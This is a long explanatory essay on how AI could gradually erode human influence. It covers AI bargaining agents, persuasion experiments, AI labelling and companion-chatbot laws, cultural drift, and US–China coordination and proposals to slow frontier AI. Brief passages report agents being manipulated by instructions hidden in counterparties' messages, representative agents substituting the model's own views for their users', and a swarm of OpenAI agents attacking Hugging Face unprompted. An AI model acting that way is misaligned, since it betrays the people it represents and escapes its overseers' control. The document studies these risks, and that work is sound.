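One critic asked what a loyal representative could do for a labourer whom robots had completely outclassed. The labourer would have nothing to offer, and even a brilliant negotiator needs something to trade or withhold. The critic also argued that while AI is still limited, clever and well-staffed organisations will get more out of it than ordinary people will, and that by the time it is so capable that the user's skill no longer matters, ordinary people will already have lost their power.

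The dilemma may be overstated. An AI that is only as good as an average lawyer adds little to a company with a hundred excellent ones, but it could be very valuable to a tenant who has none. People also still have leverage through their votes and jobs, and representatives could help them use it to win voting shares, constitutional guarantees, or a minimum number of human police officers. Once people had lost that leverage, representatives could only defend what their clients had already secured. The critic's objection is therefore strong against a plan that relies on representatives after that point, but weaker against one that uses them now.

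### How unequal representatives bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI representatives with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had a budget of $100, and for one week their agents bargained on the company's messaging platform without consulting them. In the version of the market where the deals were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

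The researchers also ran three versions for comparison. In two, they secretly gave each person an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. When the same item sold more than once, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

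People didn't notice the difference, and gave the two models' deals nearly identical ratings for fairness. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so the exact amounts may not apply elsewhere. But if people can't tell that their representative is weak, competition between suppliers won't necessarily improve it. An independent tester would have to give different representatives the same bargaining tasks and publish the results.

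In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues simulated bargaining over more expensive products, including cars and houses. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer earned 9.5% less on average than strong sellers did. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid up to about 2% more, or $600 on a $30,000 car. The least reliable model exceeded its client's budget in almost 12% of cases. Those models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but the gap between strong and weak models remains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that a model's capability determines both how much value it gains and how reliably it avoids contracts that leave its own side worse off.

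Capable models can also bargain badly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that AI negotiators correctly worked out what the other side wanted, then often conceded it without getting anything in return. Even a loyal representative that did this would be a poor choice for negotiating against a company.

Giving everybody the same model might not make representation equal either. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for AI buyers and sellers. Results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions. Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively, but the two findings are compatible. Tone is only one part of an instruction, and Anthropic's experiment, with 69 people, was too small to reveal a modest effect.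 If skill at instructing AI does matter, the people who most need a representative may benefit least from having one.

### Advice that people ignore

Governments have had detailed scientific advice about climate change for decades and have often failed to follow it. A representative could likewise give excellent warnings that its client ignored. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use such help in an experiment with 243 participants. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game they could use an AI adviser that suggested moves, in another a coach that commented on their own plans, and in a third a delegate that acted without their approval. All three assistants used the same model.

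The adviser was the most popular, with 44% of players choosing it for future games, compared with 19% for the delegate. But only access to the delegate seemed to raise the groups' total gains, from about 54% of the possible maximum to about 62%, and this increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In games with the adviser, trades that began with an AI proposal created about 20% more value than those people proposed alone, but players often changed or ignored the suggestions. Haste may partly explain this, since players had only a minute per turn and the AI took more than ten seconds of it.

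Delegates avoid the problem of ignored advice by taking the decision away from the client. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a game in which a group has to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups that delegated to AI agents succeeded significantly more often, but the gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather play themselves. People who delegated everything would also be like the accountant who signs whatever her freight company's AI proposes. *Choose Your Agent* recommends a compromise: the delegate announces its decision, and the client has a short time to veto it. That would preserve the client's control only if the client still understood enough to know when to object.

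### Speaking and voting for people

Political representation adds a difficulty, because opinions have no market price to check the result against. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) showed that it is feasible to fine-tune language models to stand in for individuals when a group seeks a consensus. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) then tried delegation on a public website. Each user's agent interviews the user, keeps a written memory of their views, and can join debates while the user is away. It writes an opinion and ranks possible group statements, and the user can correct any of this later. A weekly email shows users the contribution most likely to have misrepresented them.

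The site had 159 agents at the time of the analysis. Opinions that they wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive. The researchers suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who agree will naturally sound alike. If the researchers are right, 1,000 representatives could form an impressive coalition behind a goal that came mostly from their shared model.

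In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) found a related problem when they had two models predict how almost 11,000 Americans had voted in three presidential elections. The models worked from short profiles that included age, education and ideology. They predicted about 85% of votes correctly, but misjudged some demographic groups' vote shares by 10 percentage points or more.

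Both can be true because errors may not cancel out. If a model gets 150 of a group's 1,000 votes wrong, 75 in each direction, the group's total is still correct. If it turns 125 Republican votes into Democratic ones and makes only 25 errors the other way, the total is off by 10 points. Asking the model repeatedly did not help because it repeated its mistakes. Instructing it to be fair could double the error for a group. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest error for a gender group by 22% to 42%, but leaving out race increased the average error for racial groups by over 40%. An interview would give a representative much better information than these profiles, but Habermolt suggests that even a long memory may not be enough.

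AI representatives also need protection from manipulation. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines how well AI "digital twins" can predict Brazilians' policy preferences, and how vulnerable such systems are to attackers. Anthropic warns that agents in a marketplace could be tricked into revealing secrets or following instructions hidden in another party's messages. A trick that works on one copy of a popular model might work on every copy.

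### What exists today

Companies already sell AI that advises people or acts for them. Most of the parts still missing are those that would make a representative loyal to its user and keep quality fair between users.

| Part of the proposal | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Personal advice | Ordinary chatbots |
| Action without approval at each step | Commercial products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini Agent Mode |
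| Bargaining between people's agents | Simulations and small trials such as Project Deal |
| Political representation | Research platforms such as Habermolt, and simulated voters |
| Deep access for outside trainers | Related work such as NDIF, a project that Greenblatt says has focused on access for studying models rather than customising them |
| Law for agents that make deals | According to Anthropic in April 2026, the necessary policy and legal frameworks do not exist |

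None of these experiments tested whether a representative would stay loyal when its client's interests conflicted with its developer's. Researchers could test this by asking existing assistants for help with tasks such as switching to a competitor, challenging the developer's terms or campaigning for mandatory interoperability. They could then check whether the assistants help as much as they do when the same requests concern other companies.

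## Protecting human influence over culture

An AI representative pursues what its client wants, but people learn much of what they want from the culture around them. If AI systems came to shape that culture, even a perfectly loyal representative would act on wishes that people had little part in forming. Proposals to protect human influence over culture therefore try to keep people involved in making, choosing and passing on ideas, or to preserve their ability to resist ideas.

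### How people have filtered culture so far

Kulveit and colleagues compare culture to biological evolution. Recipes, songs, customs and ideologies compete to be copied, and until now they have needed people to copy them. To spread, an idea has had to appeal to individuals, whether by helping them, moving them or exploiting their weaknesses, and it has had to leave their community able to carry on. The Shakers, an American religious sect, forbade sex, so they could grow only by converting or adopting outsiders. They dwindled from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today. A doctrine that ruined its believers would usually lose them even faster. This dependence on people has limited how much harm an idea could do, but only crudely, since many murderous ideologies have lasted a long time.

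AI can weaken the human filter on culture because it can produce and spread culture itself. Printing presses, cameras and web analytics changed how people spread, made and measured culture, but people still had to write the pamphlets and pass them on. An AI system can write a song, choose who hears it and discuss it with the listener. It can also offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from one another, so they have a reason to spend more time with it. Their changing tastes then influence what companies produce next, and much of that ends up in the training data of later models.

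Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the persona entered the training data of other models. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, later adopted a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the persona lasted partly because models could reproduce it easily, whether or not it was good for people.

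In principle, an ideology that AI systems wrote, recommended and argued for could keep spreading while its human followers declined. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish while having little effect on what most people believe.

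### The case that culture will adapt

On the optimistic view, people will learn to defend themselves against AI's influence, as they have with earlier technologies. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates worries that writing will weaken people's memories, and later critics feared novels, radio and television, but societies absorbed them all. People have also slowly learned to recognise spam and to worry about addictive social media. Kulveit and colleagues call these learned defences cultural "antibodies". AI might help people develop them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that talking to an AI could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, although a 2026 paper led by Costello found that AI could also talk people into them.

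This history is good evidence against a sudden cultural collapse, but societies can take a very long time to adapt to a new medium. Europe's early printers published manuals for hunting witches as well as Bibles, and courts executed tens of thousands of people before the last trials, about three centuries later. AI could produce harmful ideas much faster than people learn to recognise them. Earlier media also depended on people, who could withdraw their help if they came to dislike the effects. The past therefore offers little guidance about a medium that doesn't need human help.

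### How well AI already persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026 and since revised, compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

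| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it.

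The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

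In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p over the control group, and AI raised it by about 21p.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation. This supports the optimists, because one conversation with a stranger had little lasting effect. But many people talk to AI every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Their participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and might have trusted a friend far more than the AI or a human stranger.

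### Labels tell people, but do they change anything?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make their chatbots tell users they are talking to an AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), developers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish deepfakes, or unreviewed text on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. Systems on the market before August have until 2 December to add the marks. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

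The word "unreviewed" leaves a large gap, because text needs no visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A news site's only editor, reviewing 200 AI-written articles in an eight-hour shift, would have less than two and a half minutes for each. The site's readers might never learn that a machine had written everything they read about an election.

Even a label that everyone sees may not make a message less persuasive. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on policies such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 points on average. Nearly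 all participants believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views shifted. People may respond differently to a label in a long conversation, which this experiment did not test.

Labelling work as AI-made seems to affect how much people like it more than whether they believe it. Porter and Machery found in 2024 that ordinary readers could not reliably tell AI poems from those of famous poets, and rated the AI poems more highly for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Readers who were told a poem came from an AI liked it less. A label could help a human poet keep some readers, but many of them would be choosing a poem because a person wrote it, despite enjoying the AI poem more. It isn't clear how long they would keep doing that, particularly if AI poems kept improving.

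Incomplete labelling can also mislead people. Suppose 500 of 1,000 videos are AI-generated, and 400 of those carry a label. A viewer who assumes the other 600 are genuine will be wrong about 100 of them. Without labels, the same viewer might have been suspicious of all 1,000.

Labels can be useful however viewers react to them, because machine-readable marks let platforms, researchers and regulators count AI content and treat it differently. In November 2025 the music service Deezer reported that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that they accounted for only around 0.5% of listening. Deezer detects such tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. This affects what people hear much more than a label would, but a competitor that pays less for AI music than for human music has a reason to recommend it.

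### Limits on companions and on persuasion

Lawmakers have acted quickly on AI companions, chatbots that keep up something like a friendship or romance with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve US states with laws on these chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users to help if they express suicidal thoughts.

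| Rule | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | A reminder at the start, and at least every three hours, that the companion is not human |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclosure and safety measures |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | An easy way to leave, and a response to risks that users face |
| New York's second companion law | 1 January 2027 | No "unsafe" features for users under 18, in twelve categories |
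| California's SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | By default, children may use a companion for one hour at a time and two hours a day |

The newest laws regulate how companion chatbots behave as well as what they disclose. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop these chatbots from simulating romantic interest, flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Penalties for intentional violations can reach $15,000 per affected child.

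New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, also bars companions from presenting "personal opinions" to minors. *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (The Indian Express) reports that the law does not define such terms. If a companion tells a ten-year-old that the last line of her poem is lovely, a prosecutor could call that an opinion, flattery or neither. Business groups attacked the law as unconstitutionally vague as soon as Hochul signed it, according to *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026).

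These laws address real harm to children but do little to protect culture as a whole. Adults write most of a society's laws, songs and news, and the companion laws in the United States mostly require reminders and crisis support for them. California may unintentionally do more for adults, because a company that does not check users' ages has to apply the children's protections to everyone.

None of the companion laws is aimed at political persuasion of adults. The AI Act bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, but the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments won mainly by making more factual claims than anyone could match. Their results suggest a different rule that would limit political chatbots to replies no longer or faster than a person's. That would remove the AI's advantage over a coached debater in any one conversation. However, a campaign could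 still run a million conversations at once, and voters who wanted a detailed answer would have to wait for it.

A regulator could instead require accuracy and check a sample of each chatbot's claims. This would help, since audiences evidently can't check the claims themselves, but an accurate chatbot could still mislead people by choosing only the true facts that favour one side. Companies that supply the AI also have a subtler power, because they decide what their models will argue for at all. Inspectors could test for this by asking a model to argue both sides of the same hundred questions, then comparing how often it refused and how persuasive it was on each side. Without some such check, suppliers might have great influence over public debate even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI. If suppliers were checked in this way, cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with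 a much richer opponent.

### Support for human-made work

Governments could also help people keep producing culture, most simply by paying them through grants or a guaranteed income for artists. This lets artists stay in practice and make unpopular work, but it doesn't find them an audience, and a government short of money could cut the funding.

A quota could guarantee an audience for songs made by people by reserving a share of plays for them. French law has required many radio stations since the 1990s to play a minimum share of songs in French, often 35% or 40%. Inspectors can check a radio station by listening to it, but a streaming service may give every listener a different playlist, so inspectors would need the service's data. They would also have to decide whether a song counts as human-made if a person wrote the words and AI wrote the tune.

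Copyright can give companies a commercial reason to keep people involved in creative work, without a subsidy. In the United States, a work needs a human author to receive copyright, and a federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 when it refused protection for a picture that an AI system had made on its own. A studio that released a film made entirely by AI might therefore be unable to stop others from copying it. But the studio will want to involve as few people as the law allows, and it may pay somebody to claim authorship of work they barely touched.

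None of these measures ensures that human artists decide what they make. Kulveit and colleagues expect that creators may increasingly cater to AI systems, as many already cater to social media recommendation algorithms. If an algorithm favours songs that reach the chorus within 20 seconds, the human-made songs that fill a quota will follow that pattern too. Supporters of human culture therefore also need venues, magazines and radio programmes where people choose what to feature.

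### Tools that leave people able to judge

AI can make each person's ideas better while making everybody's ideas more alike. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people thought up ideas with or without AI. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT, 94% overlapped with somebody else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The experiments used older models, and a newer one might vary its suggestions more if its developer wanted that. But a single user can't notice the problem, because it appears only when someone compares many people's work.

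The shared ideas may also come from one place. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, sometimes with AI suggestions. The suggestions pulled Indian participants towards Western styles of writing, and proposed pizza as a food and Christmas as a festival. A country's literature could thrive and be written entirely by its own citizens, yet still lose some of what made it distinctive.

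People may also lose skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor chatbot designed to give hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group.

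Design therefore matters, although even the tutor's large benefit during practice did not carry over to the exam. Developers could apply the same approach to questions of opinion. An assistant might ask what its user thinks before giving a view, present the best argument on the other side, or suggest three different ideas instead of the most likely one. Experiments could test whether people who use such an assistant reason better afterwards without it.

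People may not choose such a tool. A student with homework due in ten minutes, for example, wants the answer. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Schools and employers have a reason to care whether people can still work unaided, and they can sometimes choose for their students and staff, but nobody makes that choice for an adult who uses a chatbot at home.

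### Norms against handing over decisions

Social norms can influence private habits that laws can't easily regulate. People might come to find it embarrassing to let an AI decide how they vote, whom they marry or what they believe, but still think it fine to ask one for information. A town could expect its councillors to explain every vote in their own words and answer questions without an AI's help. Enforcing this would take almost no effort, because councillors who had let an AI decide would often struggle to defend their votes in public.

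The Amish, a Christian group in North America, show that such norms can survive economic pressure for generations. Their communities decide together which technologies to accept, judging each by its likely effect on family and community life, and many still refuse cars and mains electricity. They have grown to about 400,000 people. Most young people choose to stay, so the norm does not depend on forcing people to stay.

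The Amish have kept influence over their own culture but have very little over America's, which is close to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear for humanity. They also live under a government that protects their land and generally tolerates their way of life. Most people would find it harder to avoid AI on their own. As more news, entertainment and friendship passes through AI, anyone who avoids it loses touch with everyone else, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that parts of culture may become impossible to follow without it. A norm against using AI at all would probably fail for that reason, but people would have to give up much less to follow a norm against letting AI make the final decision.

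### Who decides what counts as harm

Cultures have always changed, and their older members have often thought the change harmful. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. A regulator empowered in 1950 to stop harmful cultural drift would probably have used that power against the acceptance of homosexuality. People still have no agreed standard for distinguishing drift they should resist from change they might later be glad of.

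It may be more practical to test how an idea spreads than to judge its content. A platform could turn off AI recommendations and AI-written posts for a random 1% of its users for three months. If a belief faded among those users but kept growing among everyone else, its spread would depend heavily on AI. That would give people a reason to reexamine the belief, though it wouldn't show that the belief was false or harmful. People could repeat the test without agreeing on politics.

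A government that judges what an AI says gains power over opinion. China's measures on human-like AI cover some of the same dangers as the American laws, for example by requiring companies to offer users a convenient way to exit. But the measures' aims also include national security, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Latham & Watkins reports that the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is one of the five bodies that issued them. An earlier draft barred content that endangered national security or involved illegal religious activities, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). A government could use terms like these to keep an AI companion from discussing a banned church or a protest.

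This would be burden shifting, because people would escape the influence of AI companies by giving the state more influence over what they think. Time limits, exit buttons and disclosure duties carry less of this danger, because officials can enforce them without deciding which opinions are acceptable. Bans on flattery, emotional manipulation or harmful ideas require that judgement, which democracies could more safely leave to independent courts than to a ministry.

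## Agreements between companies and between countries

Most remedies for gradual disempowerment put those who adopt them at a disadvantage. A country that taxes AI, reserves jobs for people or limits how chatbots persuade may lose business to one that does none of these. If all competitors accepted the same limits, none would lose ground to the others.

### How restraint can move power elsewhere

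Suppose an insurer with 40% of a country's customers promises that people will decide every claim, while its rivals let AI decide and charge less. If the insurer loses a tenth of its customers each year, then after ten years people will decide only 14% of the country's claims, down from 40%, even though the insurer has kept its promise.

The same can happen between countries. If two economies start out equal, but one limits delegation to AI and grows 3% a year while the other grows 10%, the first will produce only about a fifth of their combined output after 20 years. Its citizens may still have plenty of influence at home, but the other country can outspend theirs on weapons, research and foreign investment. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to face this kind of disadvantage.

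An AI company that slows down alone can't count on its rivals to wait. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Google had meanwhile released four frontier models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plans. Google may have gained nothing from Anthropic's delay, however.

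### A game between two countries

A simple game shows why two countries may race to delegate to AI even if both would prefer not to. Each country chooses whether to limit how much it delegates. The first number in each cell is country A's result and the second is country B's, measured in whatever their governments value, such as wealth and security.

| | B limits delegation | B delegates freely |
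|---|---|---|
| A limits delegation | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates freely | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B limits delegation, A gets 3 points by also limiting it and 4 by delegating freely. If B delegates freely, A gets 0 by limiting delegation and 1 by delegating freely. A therefore gains one point by delegating freely whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both delegate freely and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each if both had limited delegation.

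An agreement can change this if it penalizes cheating. As with the lender's fine for skipping review, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the gain from cheating, which is one point here. A penalty of 2 therefore deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 50%. If better AI raised the result of delegating alone from 4 to 5, the gain would rise to two points, and a penalty of 2 would not deter cheating even if detection were certain.

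Somebody also has to impose the penalty. The injured country could retaliate by delegating freely too, which would cut the cheater's payoff from 3 to 1 for every year the agreement stayed broken. That threat works only if the injured country can still catch up. If a year's head start in AI gives a lasting advantage, retaliation may do the cheater little harm by the time anyone discovers the breach.

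The game also assumes that both countries do better by limiting delegation together than by racing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a different view, held by many American policymakers and think tanks, that competition with China is zero-sum because whoever first builds something like AGI will use it to win. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no agreement can leave both better off. Negotiators would have to persuade each government that joint limits would leave it better off than racing before arguing about how to enforce them.

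### What inspectors could check

A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity, so satellites, sales records and power bills can all help to reveal it. Handing decisions over to AI leaves hardly any physical traces. A ministry that lets AI decide planning applications may have the same software, computers and staff as one whose officials study every case before deciding.

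A Cold War treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and experts on both sides could check the measurements independently. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They point out that nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system will do, and that methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet conclusive enough to serve as one.

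Inspectors might still detect delegation by sampling. Suppose a country has 400 government offices, and foreign inspectors visit 20 of them each year and test the officials with planted errors. If the inspectors recognise hidden delegation in 60% of the offices where it occurs, the government could secretly hand over 22 offices and still have a slightly better than even chance of escaping detection for a year. It would gain less than from handing over all 400, but it could add more each year. The inspectors would also need access that few governments would give a rival, particularly to their armed forces.

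AI might make such inspections less intrusive. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine suggest AI auditors that both sides could trust with secrets. Two countries might agree on an auditing program, let it examine their confidential records, and receive only its verdict on whether officials had really reviewed the decisions. But each would need proof that the other had not altered the auditor, and even an unaltered auditor could reach the wrong verdict if the records it received were incomplete.

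### Halting advanced AI

Some campaigners want to stop the development of advanced AI. According to Drago and Laine, the campaign group PauseAI wants a global body, which could overrule individual countries, to decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters or deploy a general-purpose model. The parameter limit is very low, since even GPT-2, from 2019, was larger. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

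Gradual disempowerment doesn't require superintelligence, so a ban only on systems too powerful for anyone to control could leave companies free to build everything an insurer or a ministry needed to replace its staff. PauseAI's limit would stop almost all new general-purpose models, and so would slow the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time. Even then, firms could keep handing work to existing models unless the global body withdrew those too.

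A halt would be easier to verify than a limit on delegation, because inspectors could look for large data centres. But developers keep learning to train capable models with less computing power, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* urges the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in AI's abilities. It proposes that a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one alliance should certify and restrict the most dangerous systems, drawing on methods that arms inspectors developed for rivals who did not trust each other.

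Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly argues that democracies have to lead in AI, and attributes their advantage in computing power partly to export restrictions on China. The argument that democracies must lead is strong against an American halt that China ignored, the outcome of the game where one country gets 0 and the other 4, but much weaker against a joint halt that each country could verify.

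### Slowing the frontier

Amodei's alternative is to slow development without stopping it. He set out a three-step plan in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
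3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei had become convinced because AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sped up progress since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability would give researchers time to reduce the risk greatly. The leading companies could agree to such a delay among themselves, but antitrust law may forbid some of these agreements, and he expects those to need government support.

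Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, but it may have little effect. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model might prevent criminals from misusing it, but it could worsen disempowerment, because the companies would have ever better AI while everyone else had only older systems.

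Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that broke it would face no legal penalty, so the accord doesn't change the payoffs in the game unless customers, investors or staff punish the company. Publicity might still help, particularly if outside auditors can report what they find.

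In November, Amodei called for a law that would apply only to frontier AI companies and let regulators block models that posed an unacceptable risk. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public. He prefers this law to a cap on computing power. A government agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety. He did not propose specific thresholds.

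He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, except in safety work. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. If a company produced a much better model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using their older models during the wait.

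This speed limit is the part of Amodei's plan most relevant to gradual disempowerment. It would keep people involved in AI research, where delegation is advancing fastest, and give them time to study each model before relying on it. But it would not prevent an insurer or a ministry from handing over its decisions to AI. The rest of the plan mainly concerns accidents and misuse. Amodei counts serious economic disruption among the risks of AI and says slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use it, but society would still have to use that time to adopt some other remedy.

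Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the idea that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the suggestion comes from a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the standard Anthropic sets is still far too low, and that its attempt to set an example by leading also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

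### What the United States and China have agreed

Both governments at first reacted coldly to Amodei's September essay. Trump rejected a slowdown because whoever wins in AI wins, while Beijing dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing was understandably suspicious, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that a slowdown doesn't allow it to overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. China would be agreeing to stay behind, so in the game it would get less than 3 for its restraint and might well prefer to risk a race.

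The United States and China nevertheless began to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would convene by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

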